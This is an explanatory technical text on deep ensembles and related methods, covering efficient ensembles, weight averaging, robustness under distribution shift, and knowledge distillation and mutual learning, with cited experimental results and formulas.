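Dropout gives many predictions from one trained network. During training, the program switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step. If it keeps doing so at test time, each run on the same input gives a slightly different answer, and the program can average the answers. Training takes no more computation than usual, but twenty runs take twenty times as much as one. Fort and colleagues found that the variants dropout produces stay close to the original network, so they make largely the same mistakes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report that deep ensembles matched or clearly beat dropout on uncertainty estimates.

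BatchEnsemble saves memory by having its members share one large table of weights in each layer. Each member rescales the table's rows and columns with its own short lists of numbers. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, each additional member adds 2,000 numbers instead of a million. The members still compute their predictions separately, so running them takes as much computation as running a full ensemble.

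MIMO ("multi-input multi-output") reduces the computation needed for prediction instead. In *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) gave one network three images at once and trained each of its three outputs to classify a different one. The other two images don't help an output classify its own, so the network learns to keep the three tasks separate, and almost every internal unit ends up serving only one of them. At test time, MIMO feeds in the same image three times and averages the three outputs. The extra inputs and outputs add only 0.03% to the number of weights.

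Havasi and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The "thin" networks in the table have half the usual number of filters (pattern detectors) per layer. This cuts the arithmetic to about a quarter, so four thin networks need roughly as much as one of normal width. The table gives resource use as multiples of a single network's, and the figures for training are approximate.

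| Method | Training cost | Prediction time | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1.0 | 79.8% | 0.086 |
| Four separate networks | 4 | 4.0 | 82.7% | 0.021 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 4 | 4.0 | 81.5% | 0.056 |
| MIMO, three members | 4 | 1.0 | 82.0% | 0.022 |
| Four thin networks | 1 | 1.3 | 81.5% | 0.017 |

MIMO keeps about three-quarters of the full ensemble's accuracy gain and needs only as much computation per prediction as one network, but it takes about as long to train as the ensemble. It also needs a network with spare capacity. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a standard network was too small to hold even two independent members, so Havasi and colleagues had to let the members share some training images.

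With nearly the same compute, the four thin networks were more accurate and much better calibrated than the single full-width network. On ImageNet, however, one double-width network reached 77.9% accuracy, while four normal-width networks reached 77.5% and took more than 1.5 times as long to run. The ensemble was still better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.031 compared with 0.072.

In *Virtual neural networks*, Hurtik, Vajgl and colleagues (2026) cut two small networks into blocks and assembled 20 overlapping networks from them. Together, the 20 networks reached 93.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as four separate networks (93.42%), with half as many weights but more than three times the training and running time. In the same tests, a plain ensemble of two small networks reached 92.8%, while a single network with over three times as many weights as the pair reached 92.0%.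 These figures are the best of ten runs for each method, so they somewhat overstate typical accuracy.

### Pairing a large network with a small one

Even the smallest deep ensemble doubles the cost of prediction, which is a serious obstacle when one network already strains the budget. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, instead add a much smaller network to the large one. In one possible pairing, the large network needs 15 billion arithmetic operations per image and is right on 84.1% of ImageNet, while the small one needs 1.6 billion and is right on 79.7%. The pair adds up their logits with separate weights:

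$$f_{\text{duo}}(x) = a\, f_{\text{large}}(x) + b\, f_{\text{small}}(x)$$

The program chooses a and b to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data, which takes seconds because there are only two numbers to set. If the small network is useless, b can fall to zero, and the prediction then depends only on the large network.

Across five image test sets, pairs whose small network added 10–20% to the computation were consistently more accurate than the large network alone. When the small network added less than about 10%, accuracy did not reliably improve and sometimes fell slightly. Learned weights were essential, because with equal weights the most uneven pairs did clearly worse than the large network. Even a very small second network made the pair's confidence estimates better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The large network is the best single member of each pair, so comparing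 the pair with it is the stricter of the usual comparisons with members. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the pairs with a single network 10–20% larger, and they tested only image classification.

### Averaging the weights themselves

Weight averaging avoids the extra computation at prediction time, but it can fail completely when two networks have their internal units in a different order. For example, a small network might add the outputs of two internal units, each of which multiplies the input x by a weight and replaces negative results with zero. This network computes the absolute value of x whether its weights are 1 and −1 or, with the units swapped, −1 and 1. Averaging these two versions gives weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

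Averaging works when the networks lie close together in one basin. Let θ̄ be the average of M sets of weights θᵢ. If each θᵢ is near θ̄, a network's logits f change almost in proportion to the change in its weights:

$$f(\theta_i) \approx f(\bar\theta) + \nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_i - \bar\theta)$$

The differences θᵢ − θ̄ add up to zero, so averaging both sides over the members leaves

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i f(\theta_i) \approx f(\bar\theta)$$

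The merged network behaves roughly like an ensemble that averages logits, but the approximation gets worse as the original networks move further apart. Networks close enough to merge safely tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them helps less.

A model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one pretrained network. A uniform soup includes all of them. A greedy soup starts with the network that did best on held-out data and adds each of the others only if the average doesn't get worse. According to Sadrtdinov and colleagues, soups are usually slightly less accurate than ensembles of the same networks on familiar data, but more robust when the data change. Zhou and colleagues made a greedy soup from 32 fine-tuned networks and found it better than a single one. Pairing the soup with a small separate network improved it further.

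Engineers can also average checkpoints from a single training run, a method known as stochastic weight averaging. It doesn't always help. In Hurtik and colleagues' 2026 tests on CIFAR-10, a small network scored 91.35% with averaging and 91.70% without it.

WiSE-FT merges a fine-tuned network with the pretrained network it came from:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

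Fine-tuning makes a network better at one task but can erase broader abilities that help on unfamiliar data. Setting α between 0 and 1 mixes the pretrained and fine-tuned networks, which is meant to keep some of the strengths of each, and trying another value requires no retraining. The pretrained network must already be able to attempt the task, as some image networks can when given the class names in words. Neyshabur and colleagues' measurements may explain why the two networks can be mixed. On their photographs, a fine-tuned network was at a distance of 165 from its pretrained starting point, even closer than two fine-tuned networks were to each other.

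The same arithmetic can combine networks adversarially trained against different attacks, such as one that makes small changes to every pixel and one that makes large changes to a few. The mixing proportions set the intended balance of protection between the attacks. The merged network is a new function, so evaluators have to attack it directly to measure its robust accuracy, rather than assume the originals' accuracies carry over.

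For language models, merging usually serves to combine skills. Suppose one copy of a model specialises in programming and another in mathematics. Instead of averaging the copies, an engineer can add their changes to the original model:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda_1(\theta_1 - \theta_0) + \lambda_2(\theta_2 - \theta_0)$$

If a weight starts at 0.20 and becomes 0.26 in the programming copy and 0.17 in the mathematics copy, adding both changes in full gives 0.23. Plain averaging sets both λs to one half, which keeps half of each change and gives 0.215. Larger λs preserve more of each skill but move the merged model further from the region where the approximation holds. The two changes in this example also have opposite signs, so they partly cancel. An ensemble would keep both copies intact, whereas the merged model may do worse at either skill than the copy that specialised in it.

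## Do ensembles hold up better when the data change?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles mainly to get trustworthy confidence estimates, including on inputs unlike the training data. All the members fit the same training examples, so they should give similar answers on similar inputs. Training doesn't fix their answers on unfamiliar inputs, so they should disagree there. If one network gives cat a probability of 0.95 and another gives dog 0.95, the average is about 0.5 for each, which is a useful warning that neither confident network would have given alone.

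### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They compared ensembles of ten networks with ordinary single networks, temperature scaling, dropout and some Bayesian methods, which estimate a range of plausible weights instead of one set. The data included handwritten digits, photographs, newsgroup posts and online advertisements. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they tested on distorted copies of the photographs (CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C), with 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each.

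Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortions grew stronger. On the photographs, ensembles were the most accurate under distortion, and their calibration held up best when the distortion was strong. The table gives the expected calibration error across all the distorted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
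|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its single constant comes from familiar data and stops fitting when the data change. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction once the data shifted. Most of the ensembles' benefit came from the first five members.

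Other methods sometimes did better than ensembles. A Bayesian method with the lowest accuracy on normal digits had the best Brier score on rotated and displaced ones. Ovadia and colleagues simulated change in the advertising data by replacing categories at random, and dropout overtook ensembles once the replacement rate passed 60%. They also trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA and then mixed in 60 unknown classes. Ensembles did best, but even their answers with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

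*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated part of the comparison with a different network, and deep ensembles again did best of the four methods tested. But at the strongest level of distortion, the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 95.2% to 57.5%, and its calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.206.

An ensemble of ten also has ten times as many weights as one member, which might explain its advantage. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters in their single networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and strong distortion, so the researchers concluded that size alone did not explain the ensemble's advantage.

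### Does disagreement provide the protection?

Abe and colleagues tested the explanation. They gathered 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks of 32 architectures and 78 existing ImageNet networks. They also built ensembles from five training runs of each of ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet architectures. Their shifted data included distorted photographs, CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 and CINIC-10. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are new test sets that other researchers collected by the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet procedures. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its pictures from ImageNet.

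They measured the uncertainty of a prediction p as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities:

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

This is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m U(p_m) + \text{variance of the members' predictions}$$

In the earlier example, two networks give a picture probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 for cat, and the rest for dog. Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.48, with a mean of 0.33, while their average prediction has an uncertainty of 0.455. The difference, 0.125, is the variance, which is also the ensemble's gain in Brier score.

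As expected, members disagreed more on shifted data. But each member was also less certain, and uncertain networks tend to disagree on familiar data too. Abe and colleagues therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. In most cases, the variance then differed by only a few per cent or the difference was not statistically significant, though some networks disagreed noticeably more under particular distortions. In general, the members disagreed more on shifted test sets because these contain more images that each network finds hard, not because the images were unfamiliar.

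Abe and colleagues got a different result when they ran the same check on a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions spread out as inputs move away from the training data. Its variance was much higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when they compared inputs with the same amount of noise.

An ensemble of four networks and a single wider network were almost equally accurate on CIFAR-10 (94.26% and 94.28%) and on CIFAR-10.1 (86.10% and 86.26%). Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images. Their gains on each image had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on shifted data, about what one would expect between two ensembles or two large networks. Disagreement among small networks therefore seems to indicate where a larger network would do better.

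Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this for a simpler kind of model. In a random-feature model, the internal units stay as chance set them and training adjusts only the last layer. If each model has more units than there are training examples and training uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the average of infinitely many such models is exactly one infinitely wide model. Let h be the prediction of one randomly drawn model and h∞ that of the infinitely wide one. The mean of h is h∞, so

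$$\text{Var}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[(h - \mathbb{E}[h])^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(h - h_\infty)^2\right]$$

The members' variance is thus the expected squared change from making the model infinitely wide. An ensemble and a single model with the same total number of units also give nearly the same predictions, with high probability. The proof doesn't cover real networks, because they train their internal units as well. In an experiment on Californian house prices, neural networks followed the same pattern, but less sharply.

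### Effective robustness

A network that is more accurate on familiar data is usually more accurate on shifted data too. If we plot one accuracy against the other for many networks, the points often lie close to a line. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that line:

$$\text{effective robustness} = A_{\text{shifted}} - L(A_{\text{familiar}})$$

Here A is accuracy and L is the line fitted to ordinary single networks. Suppose the line predicts 80% on shifted data for a network with 90% on familiar data, and 83% for one with 92%. An ensemble that scores 92% on familiar data and 83% on shifted data loses nine points, while a member that scores 90% and 80% loses ten. The ensemble has degraded less, but its effective robustness is zero, because the line predicts the same 83% for a single network with 92% on familiar data. If the ensemble scored 85% on shifted data, its effective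 robustness would be two points.

Abe and colleagues found that ensembles did about as well on shifted data as single networks with the same error on familiar data. One line relating error on ImageNet to error on ImageNetV2 fit both groups, explaining 99.5% of the variation in ImageNetV2 error. Cross-entropy and the Brier score gave the same result. Ensembles of different architectures, with members of similar accuracy chosen at random, followed the same trend, as did dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO. Expected calibration error was a partial exception. Single networks showed no clear trend on that measure, and on CIFAR-10.1 ensembles did somewhat better than single networks with similar scores on familiar data.

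These results are consistent with the finding that ensembles beat their members on shifted data, but they count against the idea that an ensemble has a special protection that a better single network would lack. They don't establish that a single network using the same amount of computation would do as well, because Abe and colleagues matched networks by performance, not computation. The distinction matters because widening a network doesn't always make it as good as an ensemble, as Ovadia and colleagues' wider networks show. Abe and colleagues also acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble can be difficult.

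### Combining models with different weaknesses

Most of the ensembles in Abe and colleagues' study combined networks trained in ordinary ways, which have similar weaknesses. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* instead pairs a standard model with one built to withstand changes in the data, to combine their strengths. CLIP, a network trained on images and text, can classify photographs from the class names alone. Fine-tuning it raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 68.4% to 81.7%, but lowered its accuracy on a collection of artistic renditions of objects from 77.5% to 52.4%.

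The method first applies temperature scaling to each model so that its average confidence on familiar data matches its accuracy there, then averages the models' probabilities. Without the scaling, an overconfident standard model can outweigh the other model on inputs where the other is right. The table shows average accuracy. For reversed cues, it uses the worst-scoring group in each dataset, and the ensemble's figure is approximate.

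| Model | Familiar data | Eleven natural shifts | Three shifts with reversed cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% | 60.9% |
| Shift-robust | 86.8% | 72.3% | 83.2% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% | about 75% |

On the natural shifts, combining a standard model with a shift-robust one beat the better of the two by 2.2 percentage points without losing accuracy on familiar data. Pairs of two standard models or two shift-robust models did worse, so the gain depended on combining different kinds. Weighting the two models for the best accuracy on familiar data also did worse under shift, which is unsurprising, since familiar data give no reason to favour the shift-robust model.

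The last column shows when the method fails. In one of its datasets, the task is to classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds. In training, waterbirds mostly appear against water, and in the shifted test the backgrounds are swapped. A standard model that relies on the background then tends to misclassify the bird, and averaging passes some of that error on to the ensemble. With natural shifts, the misleading cue is more often weak or absent. For example, a model trained on black bears and sloth bears may rely on the sloth bear's shaggy mane, which is of little help in classifying polar bears. The standard model's prediction then carries little information but does less harm.

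*COOkeD* (2025) also combines different kinds of models: an ordinary classifier, CLIP used directly, and a small classifier trained on CLIP's outputs. Ensembles of ordinary classifiers did well when the training labels were clean and the test images were familiar. CLIP alone sometimes did worse than one small ordinary network. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) leaves a set of pretrained models unchanged and looks for a combination that holds up under shift. It reports its largest advantage over standard ways of combining models when the shift is severe.

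### Pretrained networks and newer tests

Tests on pretrained networks have not overturned the 2022 conclusion, but few address it directly. One reason is the computation required, which, as Zhou and colleagues point out, often restricts deep ensembles to moderate-sized networks trained from scratch.

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, compared many Bayesian methods on real changes in data, such as wildlife photos from new camera locations and product reviews by new customers. For convolutional image networks, ensembles were clearly more accurate and better calibrated than single networks, even when all members started from the same pretrained network and only their last layers had different starting weights. Ensembling also generally lowered confidence, which helped overconfident networks but made some well-calibrated ones underconfident.

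On two text tasks with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, ensembles were no more accurate than single networks and almost never better calibrated. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members started too close together and ended in the same basin. That can't be the whole explanation, because the image networks also shared a starting point. Training length was similar too, with 84,000 weight updates on one text task and 97,000 on one image task. The failure may be specific to DistilBERT, since both text tasks used it.

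Results are more favourable for larger pretrained image models. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks, including mammograms from different scanners and tissue slides with different stains. Random groups of three models were better calibrated under shift than their average member, and groups of fine-tuned foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) did best. Calibrating each member before combining them worked better on shifted data, while calibrating the combined output often worked better on familiar data. Because the comparison is with the average member, we can't tell from it whether a group beats its best member or a larger network.

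Transformers, the architecture behind most language models and many image models, may not need a full ensemble. In *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), a deep ensemble averaged 57.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C. An ensemble that needs less computation, made by removing parts of a transformer, averaged 56.5% and was slightly more accurate than the deep ensemble at the two strongest levels of distortion.

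The most direct challenge to the 2022 conclusion comes from a small field. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise sleep stages in recordings from ordinary mice and tested them on recordings from mice with narcolepsy, from other laboratories, and from rats. The table gives the macro F1 score, which is the average across sleep stages of a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. Each ensemble has ten members, and the averaged network comes from stochastic weight averaging.

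| Architecture and method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, single network | 89.7 | 76.0 |
| U-Sleep, averaged network | 91.5 | 78.0 |
| U-Sleep, ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 |
| CNN-GRU, single network | 90.5 | 77.1 |
| CNN-GRU, averaged network | 91.7 | 77.2 |
| CNN-GRU, ensemble | 91.3 | 79.7 |

With U-Sleep, the averaged network and the ensemble are almost equal on familiar data but four points apart on shifted data. With CNN-GRU, the ensemble is behind on familiar data and ahead on shifted data. This is what effective robustness would look like, but the evidence is thin because the uncertainty ranges for the averaged networks and the ensembles overlap on shifted data, and Sørensen and colleagues did not test a larger single network. An ensemble of ten averaged CNN-GRU networks also scored 77.7 on shifted data, barely more than one averaged network. Spindle, an older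 sleep-scoring program that uses a single network, scored 89.2 on familiar data and 79.6 on shifted data, where it nearly matched the CNN-GRU ensemble.

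## How does one network learn from others?

With distillation, the ensemble runs only during training, and the student makes the predictions afterwards. The training examples don't need labels, because the teachers' outputs can serve as the targets.

### The distillation loss

A well-trained teacher is often too confident to provide useful targets. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network gives one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 these figures are the other way round. The ratio shows which digit each 2 resembles, but both numbers are so close to zero that they barely affect the cross-entropy. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the teacher's logits v by a temperature T before applying softmax:

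$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Suppose a teacher gives a picture logits of 8 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck.

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The student computes its own probabilities q at the same temperature. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the student's logit for class i is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. If the student starts by giving each class a probability of one third, training at temperature 1 pushes it away from truck only 1.06 times as strongly as from dog. At temperature 4, the ratio is 2.7, so the student learns that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck.

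When the correct labels y are available, the full loss has two parts:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,H\!\left(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\right) + \lambda\,H\!\left(y, q^{(1)}\right)$$

Here H(a, b) = −Σ aᵢ log bᵢ is the cross-entropy. A small λ, which gives the labels less weight than the teacher, generally produced the best results. The factor T² compensates for softening, which shrinks the gradient by roughly the same factor. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

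At very high temperatures, the method amounts to minimising the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's logits, as Caruana and his collaborators had done earlier. At lower temperatures, very negative logits have little effect on training, though they may contain either noise or useful information. In tests on handwritten digits, students with at least 300 units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Students with only 30 units did best between 2.5 and 4, perhaps because they had no capacity to spare for the unlikely classes.

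In the same tests, a large network made 67 errors on the test digits and a smaller one made 146. Training the smaller network on the large one's soft targets at temperature 20 cut its errors to 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they raised its bias toward the answer 3 by the amount that worked best on the test digits, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to the answer 3 on images of other digits.

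In speech recognition, a network trained on 3% of the labelled data classified 44.5% of short slices of speech correctly. A student network trained on the same 3% with soft targets from a teacher network reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% of a network trained on all the data. However, the teacher had also trained on all the data, so the student benefited indirectly from the other 97%.

### Copying the average, or the whole spread

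The simplest way to distil an ensemble is to average its members' probabilities and train the student to match the result. This discards the members' disagreement. Suppose every member gives one picture 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. For another picture, half the members give 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog, and the other half give the reverse. The average is the same for both pictures, so the student can't learn to tell an ambiguous picture from one the members disagree about.

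Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, separate the two cases using entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, a measure of how spread out a prediction is:

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

This is zero for the first picture and 0.49 for the second. To preserve it, they train the student to output a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of possible predictions instead of a single one. The student produces a positive number α for each class. The ratios between these numbers give the average prediction, and their sum determines how tightly the predictions cluster around it. With α = (50, 50), nearly all predictions lie near 0.5. With α = (0.5, 0.5), the average is still 0.5, but most predictions lie close to 0 or 1. Training makes the members' actual predictions as likely as possible under the student's distribution:

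$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log \text{Dir}\big(p_m \mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

The table shows their results on CIFAR-100 with an ensemble of 100 networks. The last column gives the probability that an unfamiliar photograph of a scene receives a higher uncertainty score than a CIFAR-100 test image.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Unfamiliar image ranked as more uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 69.6% | 0.093 | 75.6% |
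| Ensemble | 73.7% | 0.012 | 88.4% |
| Student of the average | 72.0% | 0.082 | 73.8% |
| Student of the spread | 72.1% | 0.049 | 83.8% |

Both students kept more than half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy. The student of the average lost nearly all of the gain in calibration and was worse than an ordinary network at detecting unfamiliar images. For the ensemble and the student of the spread, uncertainty was measured by the disagreement among each one's predictions. Using the entropy of the average prediction instead lowered their figures to 82.4% and 80.6%, respectively. Disagreement had no such advantage on CIFAR-10, where classes overlap less.

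Copying the spread of the members' predictions is difficult. The members agree more on their training images than on new ones, so the student gets few examples of disagreement. In a test with artificial data, it predicted little disagreement far from the training examples until Malinin and colleagues added inputs from that region to its training data. A Dirichlet distribution also can't represent every pattern, such as two separate clusters of predictions, and the student tended to exaggerate the spread. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) describes an alternative in which the student has a separate component for each member.

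### Why can one network hold what several have learned?

A student the same size as one member can perform nearly as well as the whole ensemble, so ordinary training on labels must fail to teach a network something it could learn. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, offer an explanation that starts from the fact that we can recognise most objects in several ways. For example, we can usually recognise a car from its wheels, headlights or windows alone.

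Suppose there are two classes, car and cat, with two features each. In 80% of pictures, both features of the correct class are visible. In 10% only the first is visible, and in the other 10% only the second. Each picture also contains one feature of the other class at a tenth of normal strength. For example, a car's headlights might look slightly like cat's eyes.

A network trained on these pictures quickly learns one feature per class, and its random initial weights determine which. With these features it classifies 90% of the training pictures correctly, and once it is confident about those pictures, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for it to learn the missing features, so it memorises those pictures by their random noise. It then classifies 100% of the training pictures correctly, but only 90% of new ones.

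An ensemble can recognise features that some of its networks miss. If each network is equally likely to learn either car feature, the chance that ten networks all learn the same one is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. The ensemble averages raw outputs, so a network that recognises a car feature contributes a strong signal for car, while one that misses it contributes at most a faint signal for cat. A majority vote would be less reliable, because the networks that miss the feature could outnumber those that recognise it.

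The student then learns from the ensemble's small outputs. For a picture of a car that has a faint cat feature, the ensemble outputs about 2 for car and 0.1 for cat. A student that lacks that feature outputs zero for cat, so it has to learn the feature to match the 0.1, even though it already classifies the picture correctly.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version. Let μ be the share of inputs in which one of the two features is almost absent. A single network has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, while an ensemble and its student each have an error of at most 0.001μ. In self-distillation, where the teacher is a single network of the same design, the student's error is at most 0.26μ. For half of the classes, the student and its teacher learn different features and together cover both. For the rest, both lack the same feature, so about a quarter of all features remain missing.

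The proof assumes a two-layer network, many classes, correct labels, and two features per class that don't overlap. Inputs with a missing feature must be rare enough that the network memorises them instead of learning from them. The self-distillation result also requires the two features to be about equally strong.

Real networks behave partly as the theory predicts. Allen-Zhu and Li trained ten networks of each design on CIFAR-100. They also trained networks jointly, by adding the outputs of several networks together and training the sum as one large network. They used ten networks for ResNet-34 but four for the wider design because of memory limits.

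| CIFAR-100 accuracy | ResNet-34 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, average | 71.66% | 81.51% |
| Ensemble of ten | 76.85% | 84.69% |
| Student of the ensemble | 73.74% | 83.81% |
| Self-distilled network | 73.14% | 83.56% |
| Trained jointly | 68.88% | 81.83% |
| Ensemble of ten students | 75.60% | 84.87% |

Self-distillation raised the wider network from 81.5% to 83.6% without a stronger teacher. Combining ten students barely improved on the original ensemble, or did worse, which suggests that the students had learned largely the same features. Joint training brought little or no gain, although the combined network had enough capacity to learn everything the separate networks learned. Random-feature models, whose internal units are never trained, behaved differently. In one test on CIFAR-10, joint training beat the ensemble by 72.9% to 70.5%, and the ensemble's student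 did no better than a single model. Dern and colleagues proved an equivalence between ensembles and wide random-feature models, but it may therefore not apply well to networks that learn their own features.

The sizes of the gains fit the theory less well. It predicts that the ensemble's student keeps nearly all of the ensemble's gain and a self-distilled network about half. With the wider design, the student kept 72% and the self-distilled network 64%. With ResNet-34, they kept only 40% and 29%. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) therefore calls the theory a possible explanation.

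### Two networks that teach each other

Self-distillation shows that a teacher needn't be better than its student. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, went further and trained two networks side by side, each learning from the labels and from the other's current predictions. Their losses are

$$L_1 = H(y, p_1) + D(p_2 \,\|\, p_1), \qquad L_2 = H(y, p_2) + D(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)$$

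where D(a‖b) = Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/bᵢ) measures how far prediction b is from prediction a. For each batch, the program first updates the weights of network 1. It then recomputes the predictions and updates network 2, with γ as the learning rate:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 - \gamma\,\nabla_{\theta_1} L_1, \qquad \theta_2 \leftarrow \theta_2 - \gamma\,\nabla_{\theta_2} L_2$$

The gradient of L₁ with respect to network 1's logits is

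$$(p_1 - y) + (p_1 - p_2) = 2\left(p_1 - \frac{y + p_2}{2}\right)$$

Network 1's prediction therefore moves towards the midpoint between the label and its peer's prediction. If the label is cat and the peer gives cat 0.6, dog 0.3 and truck 0.1, the target is 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. If the peer wrongly gives dog the highest probability, with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the target is still 0.6 for cat and 0.35 for dog. The labelled class always gets at least half of the target, so a mistaken peer can make network 1 less certain but can't give a wrong class a larger share than the labelled one.

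Both networks soon fit the labels, but because they start from different weights, they arrive at different estimates for the remaining classes. Each network learns from the other's estimates. If Allen-Zhu and Li are right, each also picks up features that only the other had found.

When the two networks make the same prediction, D is zero, so neither network changes the other's. Only the label can then correct a shared error. If the label is also wrong, training reinforces the error. Mutual learning makes the networks more alike, which could weaken an ensemble of them. But in Zhang and colleagues' test of recognising people across different cameras, an ensemble of mutually trained networks beat an ensemble of independently trained ones.

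On CIFAR-100, two small networks that each scored 69.0% when trained alone reached 71.2% and 70.8% when trained together. A large network improved from 78.7% to 80.3% by training alongside one with less than a tenth as many weights. Zhang and colleagues also found that mutual learning worked better than distillation from a finished teacher, which raised a small student to only 69.5%. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, traced this disadvantage to an overfitted teacher. A teacher that has memorised its training examples provides little information beyond the labels. When they used a version of the teacher from a different point in its training, ordinary distillation reached 70.7%, the same as mutual learning.

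### Learning from data that another network has seen

Anil and colleagues used the same idea, which they call codistillation, to speed up the training of a language model on a very large set of web text. Each network first trains on labels alone, because early predictions aren't much use, and then also learns to match the average prediction of its peers. Two groups of 128 processors each trained one network and occasionally exchanged copies of the weights. Each group used the copy it received only to compute the other network's predictions, which mean the same thing in both networks even when their weights don't correspond.

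Codistillation reached the single network's best result in half as many steps. Doubling the processors working on one network had not produced a similar gain. When both networks trained on the same text, codistillation was only slightly better than training alone, so most of the benefit came from each network learning, through the other, about text it had not trained on.

Organisations that can't pool their data could also exchange predictions on a common set of inputs while keeping their own examples private. Exchanging weights would reveal more, since weights are, as Anil and colleagues put it, a compressed representation of what matters in the data.

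Codistillation also made results more repeatable. Retraining an ordinary network that predicts ad clicks changed its predicted probabilities by 0.029 on average. For a codistilled network the change was 0.019, about the same as for an ensemble of two (0.022). *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) reports mixed results when codistilling more than two networks.

### Several heads and noisy labels

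Training whole copies of a network takes a lot of memory. Song and Chai (2018), in *Collaborative Learning for Deep Neural Networks*, copy only the upper layers. The copies, called heads, share the lower layers. Each head learns equally from the label and from the average of the other heads' logits, softened at temperature 2. After training, only one head remains, so prediction takes no more computation than in the original network.

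On ImageNet, four heads reduced the error rate from 23.47% to 22.29% and took 1.75 times as long to train as one network. Distilling an ensemble of two full networks took 3.4 times as long and reached 22.65%. The shared layers receive gradients from every head, so Song and Chai divide the total by the number of heads. In a CIFAR-10 test, the gain was smaller without this step.

Another experiment used CIFAR-10 with a share of the labels replaced by random ones. Every version of the method had a clearly lower test error than a single network, and the method's advantage grew with the amount of noise. If a picture of a cat is labelled "truck", the other heads may still favour "cat" because of what they learned from correctly labelled pictures, which offsets part of the wrong label's effect. At high noise levels, the version with four heads and the most sharing lost its lead, possibly because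 its heads were too similar.

The task was easier in the test than it often is in practice, because the program drew new random labels on every pass through the data. If the mistakes were consistent, as when an annotator labels every husky a wolf, all the heads would learn the same error.

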